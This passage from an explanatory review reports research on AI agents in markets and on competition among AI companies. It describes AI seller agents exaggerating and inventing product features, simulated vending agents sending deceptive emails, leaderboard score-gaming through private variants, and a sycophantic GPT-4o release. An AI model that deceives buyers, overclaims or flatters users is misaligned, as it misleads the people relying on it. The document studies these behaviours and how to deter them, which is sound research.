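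Agents that resisted manipulation could still be poor judges of quality. Every model chose the first offer it received at least 60 per cent of the time, and some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so 100 per cent of the time in some tests. A business would therefore gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. The benefit to customers also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

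### Sellers that write their own claims

In that market, the researchers wrote the false claims, but in *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), AI sellers wrote their own. They sold real data tools, which other software can use to look up information such as the price of an Amazon product or an Instagram account's follower count. Ten tools competed on each platform. Tang, Bai and colleagues had already run every tool on every target, so they knew which tools could answer each of the 360 questions buyers would ask.

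Each seller saw a real example of its tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool chosen more often. It could rewrite its description, in at most 300 characters, before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were two current coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which saw only the descriptions.

All five seller models began to claim more than their tools could deliver. The original Amazon descriptions promised an average of 0.4 types of data that the tool usually failed to return. By the last rounds, the average had risen to between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and to 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

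The moderate exaggeration did buyers little harm. In 11 of the 16 markets with the other four models, buyers answered more questions at the end than at the start, probably because the longer lists of data also contained true information that the original descriptions had left out. Competition therefore increased both disclosure and exaggeration. But the best tool often lost customers to other capable tools.

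With Gemini as the seller, buyers' success rate in the Amazon market fell from 89 to about 30 per cent, close to the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random. Sellers copied the most popular descriptions until they all sounded alike, and buyers mostly picked whichever tool came first in a randomly ordered list. In the Instagram market, the success rate fell from 77 to 40 per cent. One seller attracted buyers to a tool that could answer none of the Amazon questions by describing it as a product search tool.

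These buyers were far more capable than the ones in Microsoft's experiment, but they had only the sellers' descriptions to go on, with no evidence to check them against and no rival able to tell them that a claim was false. Competition made all five seller models overclaim. The incentives were identical in every market, but the amount of exaggeration depended on the model, and only one exaggerated enough to make the descriptions useless.

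Li, Petersson and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending businesses in a simulation. A classifier labelled 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, and the odds of that label were 1.58 times as high when an agent was low on stock. None of the agents had been trained in the market, so deception doesn't require the kind of training that El and Zou used.

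Training for business success may add little to the deception that an incentive already produces. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), agents with a conflicting incentive deceived in 51 per cent of cases before any extra training. Rewarding them for business outcomes led to no clear increase, though the experiment could have missed a modest one. One form of honesty training reduced the rate to 40 per cent.

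### Making false claims expensive

The simplest remedy is to tell the seller to be honest. When Tang and colleagues added a sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, Gemini's exaggeration became mild. But in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that AI merchants under pressure to win sales invented product features in 63 to 80 per cent of listings despite an instruction to be honest. Those merchants knew only some of their product's real features, which may have led them to invent the rest. The company that profits from the exaggeration also usually writes the instructions.

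Yang and colleagues therefore designed a penalty for an online marketplace that cannot check claims and sees only customers' complaints. A seller's rating r runs from 0 to 1, and after each round the marketplace lowers it by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ is an allowance for mistaken complaints, and c sets the overall severity. In their simulation, τ is 7.5 per cent and λ is 3.6. An honest seller with mistaken complaints from 6 per cent of customers loses nothing. If 20 per cent complain, the formula counts the 12.5 points above the allowance. The penalty for a seller with a perfect rating is then 4.6 times as large as for one with a rating of zero, because Yang and colleagues assume that misled customers are less likely to complain about a seller they trust.

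The AI merchants fabricated freely when their ratings could not fall, and much less when lying reduced their sales. The penalty worked together with a short instruction to reconsider what might have caused the loss, which a merchant received only after its score had dropped. Just explaining the rating rule in advance did not lead to the same self-correction.

Complaints can only deter lies that customers eventually notice. The simulation gives every misled buyer some chance of complaining, but someone who buys a "clinically tested" vitamin pill may never learn that no test took place. A marketplace for data tools can do better because it can observe the tools running. Tang and colleagues suggest showing buyers each tool's description alongside a record of what the tool returned, so that buyers could check the description.

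## AI companies competing for the same users

Unlike the buyers of data tools, who had only the sellers' descriptions, a chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question, and can switch companies if one keeps giving bad advice. Collina and colleagues investigate when this kind of competition protects a user from companies that all have their own interests. Their theory requires the companies' biases to roughly cancel out.

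### When biases cancel

Let u(a, y) be the user's score if she takes action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be company i's score for the same outcome. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages a convex hull, so this is known as the convex hull condition. The weights only have to exist, and nobody needs to know what they are.

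The earlier example of a doctor and several drug companies shows how this works in numbers. Suppose that the doctor has two AI advisers and must choose between drugs A and B, and that each drug is right for half of her patients. She scores 70 for the right drug and 40 for the wrong one. Each model's sponsor cares about the patients as much as she does, but gains 20 points when she prescribes its own drug and loses 20 when she prescribes the other. (The numbers are invented.)

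| Outcome | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 70 | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 40 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70 |

Company A wants every patient to get drug A, even those who need drug B. But the average of the companies' scores always equals the doctor's score, so the gap between them, ε, is zero.

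If neither model helps and the doctor gives everyone drug A, she averages 55, company A 75 and company B 35. If company B then made its model completely candid, the doctor would always choose correctly and all three would average 70. Company B therefore has a strong reason to make its model candid, and company A would have the same reason if the doctor gave everyone drug B. Whenever the doctor averages less than 70, at least one company also averages less than 70 and would gain by making its model candid.

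Now suppose that both companies also gain 10 points whenever the doctor pays for a second session with the models. Their average exceeds her score by 10 in those cases and by nothing in the others. Adding a constant c of −5 reduces the largest error, ε, to 5. The theory guarantees the doctor everything except 2ε, so her guarantee falls from 70 to 60, a drop equal to the companies' shared gain.

Both companies may hide the same thing from the doctor. Suppose that a needless second session wastes time worth 8 points to her. Each company shares that loss but gains 10 points from the session, so neither has a reason to have its model tell her that she could skip it. If the wasted time were worth 12 points, both would have a reason to tell her. Competition therefore still limits how much a shared bias can harm her, but it doesn't protect her from losses below that limit.

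### Three guarantees

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, each for a different kind of user. The first, described in the opening section, applies to a user who consults all the models and responds perfectly. To limit her loss to 2ε, they also assume that a completely loyal model could lead her to the best action, given everything she and the models know.

The second result allows for a less calculating user. In each round of conversation, she honestly tells every model how good she thinks each action is, and at the end she usually picks the action that looks best. A loyal model now only has to give her a good estimate of each action's value. The theorem also assumes that her information and the models' are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful, as with two thermometers in the same room. The assumption fails when the pieces of information are useful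 only together, like two halves of a password.

This user loses up to 2ε, plus extra losses from imprecise estimates and from sometimes picking a worse action. The theorem guarantees that these extra losses stay below 10 points out of 100 only if the conversation lasts more than 10²⁷ rounds, even with only two possible actions. This is a worst-case figure, and real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a conversation of ordinary length.

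The third result most closely matches how people choose a chatbot. The user tries every model, works out which would serve her best on average, and then uses only that one. She does at most 2ε worse than she would with a loyal model, and the theorem holds without any assumption about how her information relates to the models'. If the model she chose served her worse than that, at least one company would gain by offering a loyal model and winning her over.

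The companies in these theorems care about what the user does, even when she is using a rival's model. Actual AI companies also want her to choose their own model, since they earn money from her subscription. That could strengthen their incentive to serve her well, but only if she can tell which model serves her well.

### One persuader or several

Earlier theories reached similar conclusions under different conditions. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), each party can run any test it likes, including one whose errors are correlated with a rival's. This makes the setting Blackwell-connected, so competition doesn't reduce the information revealed. If the contest is also zero-sum, the parties reveal all the information in most cases.

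Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that competition can also bring everything out when the parties' tests are independent of each other, as when two lobbyists commission separate reports. In a zero-sum game, if the judge's remaining doubt favoured one party, the other would reveal more. Since either party can always reveal everything, both end up exactly as well off as if everything came out. Everything does come out in every equilibrium if and only if the parties' payoffs are "globally nonlinear", which roughly means that, for any two possible states, some party cares how much the judge learns about which one is true. But if the parties can run only a few kinds of test, competition can reduce the information the judge receives.

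Rivals can also inform people when each controls only the evidence about itself, as in the drug trials example from the first section. Au and Kawai (2020), in *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders*, found that each of several similar competitors reveals more as others join, but that they approach full disclosure only as their number approaches infinity. In a laboratory experiment, Wenhao Wu and Bohan Ye found that two competing persuaders who spoke in turn revealed more in total than one did alone.

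With only one adviser, the user may gain nothing. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a user answering a series of yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI system that has the correct answers but whose goal is to get her to say yes as often as possible. Suppose the user is a doctor and 30 of her 100 patients need a certain drug. The system recommends it for those 30 and for 30 others. Each recommendation is then as likely to be right as wrong, and Yachbes and Tardos assume that the user follows advice with even odds. The doctor makes the right decision for 70 patients, the same number as if she had never prescribed the drug.

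If the answers to different questions are independent, the adviser never improves the user's score. If they are correlated, it may raise her score, but by no more than 50 per cent. The largest improvement that Yachbes and Tardos demonstrate is about 26 per cent. Their result limits how much a single biased adviser can help, whereas Collina and colleagues' theorems guarantee a minimum when several advisers compete.

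Having several advisers doesn't ensure good decisions if they ignore each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Suppose 60 of 90 defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who expects to speak alone reveals nothing, because the judge will convict everyone anyway. A defence lawyer who also expects to speak alone presents 30 of the guilty defendants as indistinguishable from the 30 innocent ones, and the judge acquits all 60. The judge gets 30 cases wrong, even though the two lawyers' interests add up exactly to the judge's.

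### One model for everyone

Most AI companies serve millions of people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. If each company can offer every user a different model, and a version of the convex hull condition holds for each user, every user does nearly as well as they would with a model aligned with their interests that has all the companies' information.

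If each company has to offer everyone the same model, that guarantee can fail completely. A company that withholds a fact because it dislikes what some users would do with it also withholds it from everyone else. In the researchers' example, all the companies do this and the users learn essentially nothing. A stricter condition restores the guarantee under some further assumptions, but in tests on opinion polls the companies' models fitted this condition less well than the weaker one, with errors about 40 per cent larger.

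The theorem assumes that each user knows how the models offered to her behave, but personalisation makes this harder to find out. If every user's model is different, she can learn less about her own from reviews, published tests and other people's complaints.

### Testing the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of many imperfect models can match a user better than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios using a prompt that represented the user. It then rated them again using 100 rewordings of that prompt, which represented companies' failed attempts to match the user's values. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single rewording. In a similar test with real people's film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent.

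The weights mattered, because a simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single version. In a third test, weighted averages of nine language models' opinion-poll answers also matched individual Americans' answers better than any one model's did.

The researchers also simulated up to six companies competing to be chosen. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, she gained significantly when a second company joined the first.

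These tests support the idea but don't show that the condition holds in the actual market. Testing a hundred rewordings of one prompt on one model is not the same as testing models from a hundred companies. The tests also measured average squared error, whereas ε in the theorem is the largest error for any action in any state. A set of models could match a user closely on average and still share a serious bias on one subject, such as how much time she should spend with them.

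### Errors that rivals share

The convex hull condition might also hold because companies try to serve the user and fail in different ways, so their errors average out. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models this would take if the models' errors were independent. With ten possible actions and ten possible states, a simple average of about 1,660 models is enough for a 95 per cent chance of keeping ε below 5 points out of 100. Better weights might reduce that number, but only a handful of companies make the leading models.

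Competing models' errors are also correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

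This makes a second opinion less useful than it seems. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on one question on average, and they may give different answers to it. If they get five of the same questions wrong and agree on 60 per cent of those, they will give the user the same wrong answer to three questions. Rivalry doesn't expose an error that neither company knows about. Even the loyal model in the theorems would repeat the error, because it has only the information the companies have.

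### Contests for users' votes

The third theorem assumes that the user can work out which model serves her best. Many people and companies have instead relied on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard launched in 2023. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site uses a statistical method to turn the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-ranked model about 64 per cent of the time. Each vote is a zero-sum contest, but neither model can point out an error in the other's answer, and most voters probably don't check the answers.

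In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored high enough to rank second on the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when it was added to the leaderboard. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to voters. Meta said that it experiments with many custom variants, and it denied training its models on test questions.

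LMArena, which runs a leaderboard of AI models, allowed some companies to test many models and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models placed between them. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, luck alone would make the best score about 20 points too high on average.

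Choosing among different variants can raise the score further, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Collecting new votes after a model's release can remove the part of the gain due to luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant voters like best.

Companies can also train on the leaderboard's questions and votes. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data. When Singh and colleagues increased its share of a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test designed to resemble the leaderboard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The benefits on other tasks were limited, so the model had mostly learned what does well on the leaderboard.

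LMArena disputed the study's analysis. It said it invites every company to submit more models, and that one company's choice to submit more is not unfair to the others. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to ban score withdrawals and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Critics still cite their findings in late 2026. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses them to argue that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers rather than how well it does on long and consequential tasks.

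### Flattery and user ratings

AI companies also collect ratings from their own users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas so readily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believed had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check.

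OpenAI's usual tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released it. The company had no specific test for flattery. It later promised to add one and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

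Users don't always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices about investments, charitable giving and other matters, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the choice a person was leaning towards than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and they made slightly smaller errors on questions with a right answer. The arguments it raised against their view seem to have been useful.

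A more flattering version of the chatbot did not have this moderating effect. People rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already provide about as much flattery as users want. Their experiment covered short conversations about mostly impersonal decisions, so people might want more flattery when they ask about their own quarrels or business ideas.

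The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has not increased significantly since 2024. Competition may therefore have kept flattery from growing without removing it. A bias that all the companies share does not cancel out in any weighted average, and users can't avoid it just by switching companies.
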